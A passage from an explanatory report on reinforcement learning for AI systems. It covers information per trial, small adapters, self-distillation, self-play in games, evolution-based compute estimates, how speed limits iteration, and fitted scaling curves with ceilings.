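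An RL trial yields at most one bit of information, however long it is. Ord notes that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on each competition mathematics problem, or less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that a trial takes about a million tokens. Pretraining on a million tokens would supply about 3 million bits, so RL on such tasks provides roughly a millionth as much information for the same computation.

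The figure of 3 bits per token is probably too high for pretraining. Ord checks it against GPT-4, which had about 10<sup>12</sup> parameters and 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of training text, by assuming that each parameter stores about 30 bits. Experiments suggest that networks store about 2 bits per parameter, which would reduce the total to 0.2 bits per token. Surprising text also doesn't always teach a model something useful. Each digit of a random telephone number carries 3.3 bits, but the model learns nothing from it that would help with any other text. Even at 0.2 bits per token, pretraining would provide 200,000 times as much information as a million-token trial from the same number of tokens.

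Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits, and that some information is worth more than other information. For example, whether a program works always matters to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty online comment hardly matters. Ord's best guess is that RL produces deep skill in the areas it covers but less breadth than pretraining. In the 2010s, RL systems became far better than people at Go or particular Atari games, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another.

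A fixed disadvantage, even a millionfold one, would increase the computation needed for every improvement by the same factor, so it would not by itself make progress slow down over time. Progress would slow if trials kept getting longer, because each bit would then take more computation than the last. If trials get longer in proportion to the number already completed, total computation grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computation allows only 10 times as many trials.

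### Small adapters

An experiment in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) fits the idea that RL supplies little information. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a network's original parameters unchanged and trains a small "adapter" that it adds to them. At rank 1, the smallest setting, each matrix's adapter is a column multiplied by a row, like the noise in EGGROLL.

When a Llama model was trained with RL on mathematics problems, training only rank-1 adapters worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to predict the tokens of worked examples, small adapters did worse than full training once the training data exceeded what they could store.

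The company had expected this result. RL's update after a trial is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction is the change that would make the sampled answer more probable, and it can be calculated without knowing the reward. Only the number depends on the reward, so if it can take *B* different values, one trial can convey at most log<sub>2</sub> *B* bits about what earns reward, whatever the model's size. One of the runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, or about 320,000 bits at one bit per answer, and its adapter had 3 million parameters.

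This calculation shows that the adapter was large enough, but it doesn't measure how much the model learned. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold about 6 million bits, so it would also have been large enough if each trial had supplied 18 bits. The limit of about one bit applies only to policy gradient methods with a single reward at the end. Thinking Machines Lab points out that an algorithm that also learned to predict what happens during a trial could gain much more. For example, an agent that runs a program sees pages of output, but current RL methods make little direct use of it.

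### Why a few bits can be enough

RL often produces large gains within tens to thousands of updates, much faster than the small amount of information in its rewards would suggest. Ten updates of pretraining achieve almost nothing. One explanation is that most of the information in pretraining text is irrelevant to any given task, while each bit of reward concerns success at the task. Another is that pretraining leaves little for RL to do. If a model already has 1,000 ways of approaching a problem and one of them is reliable, picking it out takes only 10 bits. Learning arithmetic and English from scratch would take far more bits than RL could supply in any reasonable number of trials.

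In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small the change can be. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, using TinyLoRA, an adapter that can have as few as one trainable parameter. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Trained parameters | RL | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
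| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

At 16 bits each, 13 parameters take up 208 bits. The RL run had about 90,000 trials (7,500 problems with four answers each, repeated three times). At one bit per trial, it could have received up to 90,000 bits, but the adapter could store at most 208. Supervised fine-tuning supplied more bits per example but needed an adapter 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same accuracy. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked example doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to store incidental wording along with the method. In RL, useful features correlate with reward and irrelevant ones don't, so the irrelevant ones cancel out over many trials.

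These results support the view that the information's relevance matters more than its quantity. However, some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format the test required, because the same model scored 88 percent without this training in another of the paper's evaluations. On harder mathematics tests, training only 196 parameters still produced 87 percent of the improvement that came from training all of them. All the tests were in mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems.

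Token-by-token training can even harm a model when it carries no new information. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a model that became worse at following instructions after training on a sample of its own answers. This probably happened because any finite sample differs by chance from the model's usual behaviour, and the model learned those differences.

Thinking Machines Lab also compared the two kinds of feedback directly. It trained a model with RL for 70 updates, then used it as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy wrote its own answers, and the teacher graded each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. This method, called on-policy distillation, brought the copy up to the teacher's level in fewer than 10 updates, with 50 to 100 times less computation.

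This experiment partly supports both views. Feedback on every token was much more efficient, as expected from the information argument. But an answer can contain thousands of tokens, so if the speed-up depended only on the number of bits, it would be in the thousands. The number of updates fell by a factor of only 7 to 10. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to find the strategy, which the teacher had already found through RL. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that most of the computation in RL goes to searching for good strategies and little to learning them once found.

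### Can trials give more than one bit?

A developer whose model is already the best available has no stronger model to distill from. One alternative is to score each step of an attempt instead of only the outcome. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes process reward models, which are trained to do this scoring, as a way to recover the detailed feedback that outcome-only RL discards.

Another alternative, self-distillation, uses the model as its own teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDPO, a method for tasks where a failure comes with an explanation. Suppose a program crashes and the error message reports a division by zero on line 73. SDPO adds the message to the model's prompt and recalculates the probability the model assigns to each token of its original program. Tokens that now look like mistakes become less probable,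 and the model is trained to match these new probabilities without seeing the message. The extra step takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write a new program.

On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8 percent accuracy, compared with 41.2 percent for an improved version of GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts. On very hard problems, it found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. Ordinary RL can't learn from such problems until an attempt succeeds, but SDPO can learn from error messages even when every attempt fails.

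SDPO also did better than GRPO on average in tests where the only feedback was a score, with 70.2 percent against 66.6. In these tests, SDPO showed the model one of its own successful attempts at a question and used it to judge the failed ones. GRPO did better on some tasks, including biology questions for both models tested.

In those score-only tests, the environment gave SDPO no more information than it gave GRPO, so SDPO's advantage must have come from using that information better. *SRPO* (2026), which describes a similar method, counts the feedback as a number of bits proportional to the answer's length. That overstates the new information, because the teacher is the same model with a little more text in its prompt, and most of the detail in its judgements comes from what the model already knew. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) likewise turns a single "wrong" into a grade for every token,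 by having the model revise its own answer. In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), the reward determines whether an answer's tokens become more or less probable, and the self-teacher determines only how much each token's probability changes.

More detailed feedback doesn't always help. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) reports that token-level distillation could not replace scores for each step when agents repaired software. Success depended on a few decisions, such as which edit to submit and when to stop, but the token-level signal was spread over thousands of tokens that made no difference. In the number-memorising test, rewarding closer guesses worked far worse than marking each guess "right" or "wrong". Learning took 7,004 trials instead of 19 when *N* was 10, and had not succeeded after 10,000 trials when *N* was 100. The networks apparently kept giving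 near misses because these earned partial credit.

In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) recommend using both kinds of feedback in turn. In their experiments, sparse rewards were most useful for models that could discover better behaviour, and token-level teaching was better for passing that behaviour on to a smaller model.

### Why these bits can't be compared with evolution's

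Natural selection also works from outcomes alone. An animal's early death doesn't show which gene was to blame, just as a failed trial doesn't show which step went wrong. Useful genes and steps become apparent only over many attempts, because they turn up more often among the successes. Selection has no equivalent of an error message, and for a large animal each trial can last decades.

Bits per trial and bits per generation count different things, so dividing one by the other doesn't show how much faster AI learns than evolution. Suppose that half of a population of 1,000 animals survives to breed. Under the method behind the stricter biological limits, selection has supplied at most one bit, because it kept one animal in two. Under the method used for RL, the same event supplies 1,000 bits, because each animal is a separate trial with an even chance of success.

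How useful a bit is also depends on what the learner already has. By one of those stricter limits, the design of the human brain gained at most 80,000 bits over the past two million years. The training run that improved a Qwen model's primary-school mathematics could have received 90,000 bits.

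## How much progress does faster iteration buy?

Faster iteration speeds up progress a lot when the whole cycle runs inside a computer, and much less when part of it has to happen in the outside world. Even inside a computer, AI systems gain skill more slowly than you might expect from the number of trials they run per day, because they usually need far more practice than people do.

### Millions of games in a few hours

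Games provide the best evidence that faster iteration can achieve in a short time what took people much longer. People have studied Go for thousands of years. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and practised only against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

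According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), AlphaGo Zero needed about five million games to become superhuman. At an hour per game, two people would have to play without a break for about 570 years to match that. The paper also gives Elo ratings, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75 percent of games. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had a rating of 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days of training. With a gap that large, the weaker program would win about one game in 4,000.

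Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to other games in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They trained a separate copy of their program, AlphaZero, for each game and gave each copy only the rules of its game.

| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Time to overtake a leading program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
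| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 24 million | 12 hours | Under 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) |

Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, is harder to learn by trial and error. A match lasts about 45 minutes and requires some 20,000 decisions from each player, who can see only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a system, OpenAI Five, to play a version with 17 of the game's 117 characters. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public, though 29 teams found ways to beat it.

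OpenAI (2019) calculated that OpenAI Five had played for about 45,000 years, averaging 250 years a day. PCGamesInsider.biz reports an estimate by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that a human professional needs up to 20,000 hours of practice, which takes nearly seven years at eight hours a day. OpenAI Five got about 270,000 times as much practice per day as such a player, but it needed about 20,000 times as much in total, so it learned only about 14 times as fast. Restarts stretched its 180 days of training over ten months, and measured over that whole period it learned about eight times as fast. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI Five ended up better than most professionals, and people already know how to plan and cooperate when they start playing.

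### Shorter cycles and more trials at once

A developer can get more trials per day by finishing each one sooner or by running more of them at the same time. AlphaZero's training did both. It spent 40 milliseconds on each move in its chess practice games, compared with a minute in its matches against Stockfish, so each practice game went 1,500 times as fast. The practice games also ran on 5,000 chips at once. Playing them all on a single chip would have taken about five years.

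OpenAI Five's games, by contrast, ran at about half the normal speed, because this let the engineers run slightly more than twice as many at once. To play 250 years of games a day at that speed, the system had to play about 180,000 games simultaneously.

Running trials faster helps more than running more of them in parallel, because trials that run at the same time can't build on each other's results. Berner and colleagues found that using eight times as much data for each update made early training only about 2.5 times as fast, so reaching the same skill took about three times as much computation. They suspected that using more data per update would help more later in training, when the remaining improvements are harder to find.

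Delays of just a few minutes also slowed learning significantly, even with so many games running. In an early design, the system finished whole games before learning from them. By then the data could be several hours old, and the model had changed so much that updates based on that data were often useless or harmful. In the final design, the system sent data for training after every 30 seconds of play and fetched the latest parameters about once a minute.

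The same limit applies in biology. Lenski's citrate-eating bacteria took about 31,000 generations, or 13 years, to appear. A thousand flasks would have made an early success more likely, but the bacteria in each flask would still have needed 13 years to reach generation 31,000.

### The computation evolution used

Evolution also ran an enormous number of trials at once. In a 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the world, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation all those animals' brains had performed. Her estimate counts floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition.

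Sempere (2022) quotes Cotra's estimate of the total computation performed by animals' brains during evolution in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*. Animals with neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> of them were alive at any moment and that the average one had a brain like a nematode worm's, which performs about 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Today's humans together perform about as much computation per second as all the worms, but they add little to the total because humans have existed for only a small fraction of that time.

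Forecasters used this figure as an upper bound. If blind selection produced human intelligence with 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, engineers who can choose what to select for should not need more. Cotra gave only 10 percent weight to the scenario in which AI needs this much computation. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky notes that Cotra projects this much computation will be affordable by 2100, and argues from this that it would be surprising if transformative AI took longer. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so evolution's total is about 200 trillion times as large. If training runs kept growing fivefold each year, as they have recently, they would close the gap in about 20 years, but their cost could not keep rising that fast.

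One objection is that 10<sup>41</sup> is far too high, because evolution did not select specifically for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that much of natural selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and that the same deadly mutations kept recurring. They think engineers could avoid such waste and save perhaps 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). This makes the figure a poor best guess but does not undermine its use as an upper bound.

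Sempere's objection matters because it implies that the figure may be too low. Brains need a world to respond to, and simulating that world could take far more computation than simulating the brains. If the world got as much computation as Cotra allowed for brains, each 10-metre by 10-metre square of the Earth's surface would get about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per second, which a single graphics card can supply. That might be enough for a detailed landscape, but it is only 10,000 FLOP per second for each worm, too little to simulate every worm's surroundings in detail. Shulman and Bostrom expect that a simpler environment that rewards reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. If they are right, Sempere's objection would matter much less.

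The upper bound also assumes that evolution would usually succeed if someone ran it again. Shulman and Bostrom warn that human existence is weak evidence of this. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone able to ask the question would live on a planet where it had. In that case, a second run with 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would almost certainly fail. They conclude that the fossil record rules out many versions of the possibility that intelligence evolves so rarely, but not all.

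Ahuja and Schmidt checked the figure in another way in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. They started from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and assumed that living things turn energy into computation as efficiently as the human body does. This gave an upper limit of 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's estimate. The agreement suggests that the count of worms is not wildly wrong, but it doesn't show how lucky evolution was.

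Cotra's overall forecast put transformative AI in the 2050s, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the error mainly to better algorithms, which reduced the number of operations developers need much faster than expected. Cotra had expected computation, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. As a result, the total computation evolution used has become less relevant to when AI will arrive.

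Karnofsky also concedes that computing power may not be enough. A developer must find a way to give the AI a huge number of attempts at the task that matters, and for some tasks this may be too difficult.

### How a slow step limits the gain

Suppose a research cycle takes ten hours, of which nine are computation and one is laboratory work. If the computation becomes 1,000 times as fast, the nine hours shrink to 32 seconds, but the cycle still takes just over an hour. It is only about ten times as fast as before. In general, if a fraction *f* of the cycle becomes *k* times as fast, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

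1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

With *f* = 0.9 and *k* = 1,000, the overall speedup is 9.9-fold. Infinitely fast computation would raise it only to 10, but keeping *k* at 1,000 and halving the laboratory work would raise it to almost 20. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law.

OpenAI Five had a slow step too, although its games ran entirely on computers. Over the ten months, engineers kept changing the training code, the model and the parts of the game the system could play. They then trained a new system from scratch using the final versions of all three. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and the new system won over 98 percent of its games against the original. Much of the ten months had therefore gone into working out how to train the system, which happened at human speed. People also do much of the work in AI research, and the supply of computation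 limits progress there too.

### Tasks that AI can replay

Brockman said there is no barrier to what OpenAI's method can do if you can simulate the problem at a large enough scale. For many problems, that condition may be hard to meet.

Patel (2026) argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that training by trial and error needs tasks that can be checked automatically and replayed many times from the same starting point. Patel calls tasks that can be replayed this way "grindable". To train a model to add a feature to a program, a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of the code and compare what they did. But a thousand agents can't practise the same purchase on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Patel thinks this is one reason AI learned to use websites and ordinary applications more slowly than it learned to code, even though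 success is easy to check in both.

| Task | Can many copies start from the same point? | Time until the result is known |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Often seconds |
| Software with automatic tests | Yes | Seconds to minutes |
| Copy of a website | Yes, once someone has built it | Seconds to minutes |
| Live website | No | Minutes or longer |
| Laboratory experiment | Only roughly, with separate samples | Hours to years |
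| Court case or new business | No | Months to years |
| Scientific theory | No | Sometimes centuries |

Developers can move a task up the table by building a copy of the real system. For example, Scale AI, which helps AI companies train their models, builds practice environments that imitate banking websites. More than half of its training work involved RL by February 2026, up from less than a quarter six months earlier, as Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*. Building the copies takes a lot of human work, but Patel expects this to change once AI can write accurate copies of applications itself.

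Nobody can copy an election or a jury in this way, and science can be slower still. In the third century BC, the Greek astronomer Aristarchus proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun. If so, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but astronomers did not manage to measure this until 1838. When Copernicus revived the idea in 1543, his model predicted the planets' positions no better than the Earth-centred model it eventually replaced. Training an AI system at that time to make accurate predictions would not have favoured his model. A faster computer can't speed up a test that requires a better telescope, though many scientific ideas are much quicker to test.

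### Does simulated practice carry over?

According to Patel, AI companies are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will produce general skills, such as making progress for weeks despite mistakes and unclear goals. A model with those skills could run a business well without first practising on thousands of them.

The successes in Go and chess are weak evidence about this bet, because the programs practised on the same game they later played. OpenAI Five is slightly better evidence. It trained only with copies of itself as teammates, but it could also play alongside humans, which surprised its developers. OpenAI also trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn a block in its fingers, and the skill worked on a physical hand. One way to make this kind of transfer more likely is to vary the simulated physics, such as the friction and the block's weight, so that real conditions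 fall within the range the system has practised on.

These results show that simulated practice can transfer when engineers understand the physics well enough to simulate it, as they do for a block. They have no comparable model of voters or judges. A product head at Scale AI told Kantrowitz that RL generalises to some extent but has "fundamental limitations". Patel regards the question as open. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that models may get worse when they handle longer texts than they trained on, and Patel takes this as a hint that skill at short tasks may not carry over to long ones.

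### Predicting results instead of testing them

Better models may need fewer real trials because they can predict which ones are worth running. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. Its network predicted which moves were promising, so it could skip most of the others. AlphaGo Zero similarly used its network to estimate who was winning, whereas other Go programs estimated this by playing out fast random games.

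Prediction can greatly reduce how often researchers must repeat the slow step. Suppose that one candidate drug in 1,000 works and a laboratory can test ten a week. If it tests candidates at random, it needs about 100 weeks on average to find one that works. If a model picks out a group in which one in 20 works, the search takes about two weeks, even though each test takes as long as before.

However, the model needs data to learn to predict. AlphaZero learned to play well from 44 million games, which were easy to generate because a computer could play them. A model that predicts how drugs behave depends on results from laboratories. Decades of published experiments give it data to start from, but they help less with questions that nobody has studied.

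Predictions can also be wrong in ways that only a real test reveals. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be, and observers found Neptune almost exactly there. The calculation saved them from searching the whole sky. Mercury's orbit had an irregularity too, and the same reasoning led astronomers to predict another planet, Vulcan. They searched for decades, but Vulcan did not exist. The prediction was wrong because it relied on Newton's theory of gravity, which Einstein replaced in 1915.

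## Do gains from longer training level off?

Gains from longer training usually shrink, but it is often unclear whether performance is approaching a limit. Scores can level off because the model has stopped improving or because the test has no harder questions left. New and harder tasks can keep a system improving for longer, but systems that write their own tasks have often got worse after improving at first.

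### The shape of a learning curve

Researchers usually plot performance against computation and fit a simple formula. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Under a power law, each doubling changes a quantity by the same factor, for example by cutting errors by 10 percent. On an S-shaped curve, the gain per doubling grows at first, peaks in the middle and then shrinks. Even the logarithmic curve has diminishing returns per hour of training, because going from 1,000 hours to 2,000 adds only as many points as going from one hour to two.

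A test score can't exceed 100 percent, so its curve must flatten even if the model keeps improving. Suppose each tenfold increase in training triples a model's odds of answering correctly. If it starts with even odds, its score goes from 50 percent to 75, 90, 96 and 99. The gains shrink from 25 points to less than 3, even though the odds triple each time. The last few points can still matter a lot. If a task requires getting 20 steps right, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes the task 12 percent of the time. At 96 percent per step it finishes 44 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent.

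Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, when they trained small language models to solve chess puzzles. The larger models soon came close to the maximum score on the easiest puzzles, so further training seemed to achieve little. The researchers had to use harder puzzles to measure how fast these models were improving.

One way to avoid the cap is to compare systems with each other instead of with an answer key. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, and compared every pair of agents on the same set of levels. The agent with the higher score won the level, and the researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings. Each tenfold increase in computation raised the best rating by about 241 points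 in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent with a lead of that size wins about four levels in five. The average game score was much harder to predict from computation.

Elo ratings can exaggerate progress, though. If one agent always scores 101 points and another always scores 100, the first wins every level, and their ratings end up far apart.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to study how RL improves language models. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 others. After an initial period, its score followed an S-shaped curve:

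*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

Here *R* is the score after an amount of computation *C*, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting score and *A* is the ceiling. The model has made half of its total gain when *C* reaches *C*<sub>mid</sub>, and *B* controls how steeply the score rises.

For example, if *R*<sub>0</sub> is 0.3, *A* is 0.7 and *B* is 1, the score is 0.50 at *C*<sub>mid</sub>, and the next three doublings of *C* raise it to 0.57, 0.62 and 0.66. The gap to the ceiling shrinks from 0.20 to 0.13, 0.08 and 0.04. When *B* is 1, the formula is the same as that of the curve with a ceiling that underestimated how much Lenski's bacteria would keep improving.

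For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-shaped curve to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, then trained for another 50,000. The score stayed close to the curve's prediction, which had a ceiling of 0.645. A power law fitted to the same data had a ceiling of 1.0. When the researchers started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve's stayed at 0.645. The choice of formula can therefore determine whether a forecast includes a plateau.

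The 100 percent cap can't explain a plateau at 65 percent. Khatri and colleagues found that the training method and the size of the model both affect where the plateau lies.

| Change | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Not the main effect |
| A different rule for weighting answers from slightly older versions of the model | Much higher | Faster in the combined method |
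| Larger batches of answers per update | Higher | Slower at first |
| Room for longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher | Slower at first |
| A larger model | Much higher | Passed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL computation |
| Sending new parameters to the answer-writing chips without waiting | About the same | Much faster |
| A different way of normalising rewards | About the same | About the same |

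The result for arithmetic precision shows that a ceiling can come from something as mundane as rounding. Large RL systems use one program to write answers and another to update the model. Because the two programs round numbers differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to each token. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so small differences can disrupt learning.

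Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one method, ScaleRL, and undid them one at a time. Most of these versions had nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. For instance, undoing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though the fix helped a larger one. Several of the choices probably protect against the same kinds of instability, so removing one does little harm. This makes it hard to attribute any part of the ceiling to a single choice.

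Short trials can also lead developers to choose a method that levels off at lower performance. Small batches and short answers looked better early on, but large batches and long answers later overtook them.

### When a run is too short to show the ceiling

The middle of an S-shaped curve is almost straight when computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The table extends the earlier example and compares it with a logarithmic curve that matches it at *C*<sub>mid</sub>/2, *C*<sub>mid</sub> and 2*C*<sub>mid</sub>.

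| Computation | S-shaped curve | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| *C*<sub>mid</sub>/4 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| *C*<sub>mid</sub> | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4*C*<sub>mid</sub> | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 16*C*<sub>mid</sub> | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 256*C*<sub>mid</sub> | 0.70 | 1.03 |

Between a quarter of *C*<sub>mid</sub> and four times *C*<sub>mid</sub>, the curves differ by little more than a percentage point, which is less than the noise in many tests. Above that range they diverge, and the logarithmic curve eventually predicts an impossible score.

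Cheng and colleagues found the same ambiguity in real runs. For two Qwen models, one trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and coding, both formulas fitted the first 200 updates about equally well. They then continued training to 350 updates, nearly doubling the computation. The mathematics model's scores stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, while the other model's scores began to flatten, as the S-shaped curve predicted.

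The fitted ceilings were unreliable. On a set of programming problems, the same scores from the model trained on both subjects gave a fitted ceiling of 48.5 percent when the researchers measured computation in GPU-hours and 38.0 percent when they measured it in updates. For the model trained only on mathematics, the fitted ceiling on these problems was 100 percent, although the model scored about 35 percent after 200 updates. Cheng and colleagues warn that such values do not establish long-run limits.

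They also offer an explanation for why both formulas work. In their theoretical model, scores rise because valid strategies become more probable, as in the replicator equation. Over a limited stretch of training, a logarithmic curve and an S-shaped curve both approximate that process well, so a good fit is not evidence that either formula will hold much beyond that stretch.

### How pretraining changes the gains from RL

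Shen and colleagues asked whether the results of RL can be predicted from the pretraining that came before it. Chess made this affordable, because small models can learn it and a computer can check every move. They pretrained models of several sizes on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on puzzles. They combined the results of 36 runs, with up to 680 million parameters, into one formula:

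*R* = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × (log<sub>10</sub> *C* − log<sub>10</sub> *C*<sub>ref</sub>)

*L* is the model's loss after pretraining, *N* is its number of parameters, *T* is the number of tokens in its pretraining data, and *C* is the computation used for RL. The function *f* gives the score at a reference amount of RL computation, *C*<sub>ref</sub>, and *g* gives the gain from each tenfold increase in *C*. If *f* is 0.30 and *g* is 0.05, the model solves 30 percent of the puzzles at *C*<sub>ref</sub> and 35 percent with ten times as much RL computation.

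Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more games improved faster during RL. Ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, depending on which runs the researchers included. Ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

The formula has no ceiling because most of the runs ended before their scores flattened. Only the smallest models, with 20 million parameters, trained long enough for a ceiling to appear. Their fitted ceilings ranged from 12 to 47 percent and were higher for better-pretrained models. Shen and colleagues estimate that finding the ceilings of larger models would take about ten times as much RL computation per run.

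These results suggest that when RL plateaus, developers can make further progress by improving the pretrained model. The best split of computation between pretraining and RL also depended on the total budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share in the best runs rose from 5 to 32 percent as the budget grew. Small budgets had to go mostly to pretraining because RL worked poorly on a weak model, but at large budgets extra computation helped more when spent on RL.

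Shen and colleagues also ran a test outside chess, applying RL to versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Longer pretraining again led to higher scores and faster improvement. Because all the versions were the same size, the experiment could not test the part of the formula that depends on the number of parameters.

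### How far a fitted curve can be trusted

Khatri and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues extended their language-model runs by a factor of about two in their tests. Zheng and colleagues tested a wider range on much smaller game-playing agents. With ten times as much computation as the largest runs used for the fit, the best rating was 41 points below the prediction in Starpilot and 45 above it in Craftax. With a hundred times as much, the agents' ratings were about 80 points below the prediction in both games. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase added only 100 to 120 points instead of the expected 224, which may be the start of a plateau.

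Predictions for larger models are also less certain. When Shen and colleagues left out one model size and predicted its scores from the others, the typical error was under 2 percentage points for the three smaller sizes but nearly 5 for the largest.

A smooth trend can also hide temporary reversals. Craftax agents first learned to fight enemies, then largely stopped fighting as they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more points. During this switch, a smaller model overtook a larger one, which regained its lead only with more training. Choosing a model size based on that period alone would have led to the wrong choice. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single law applies to every RL environment.

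A doubling is a small step for AI companies. Khatri and colleagues point out that OpenAI increased RL computation more than tenfold between two of its reasoning models, o1 and o3. Companies also change the model, the data and the training method between versions, while a fitted curve applies only if these stay the same. A plateau in one run is therefore weak evidence that progress across successive models will stop.

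### Opponents that keep improving

A model stops learning from a fixed set of problems once it always solves them. In games, self-play avoids this because the opponent improves too, so AlphaZero could keep learning over tens of millions of games.

The game itself can still limit improvement, because no program can do better than perfect play. In 2021 the researcher Andy Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs on small boards of Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides. The programs' strength rose steadily with more computation, then levelled off near perfect play.

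Self-play can also cycle between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. In StarCraft II, a strategy video game, an early attack can beat an opponent who invests in long-term growth, a strong defence can beat the early attack, and long-term growth can beat the strong defence. A program that practises only against its latest version may learn each strategy in turn and forget how to handle the others.

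DeepMind's AlphaStar, presented in 2019, used a "league" to prevent this. Its main agents played against current and past versions, with more games against the opponents that still beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find the main agents' weaknesses, which the main agents then had to fix. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top rank, with all three playable races and was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. Its agents had first learned to imitate human games, so they did not start from scratch.

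The same idea can be used to evolve programs. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) describes a system that improves rules for planning delivery routes by pitting them against programs that generate difficult routing problems. The system keeps past programs from both sides, so a new rule must also handle older kinds of problems.

### Tasks that keep getting harder

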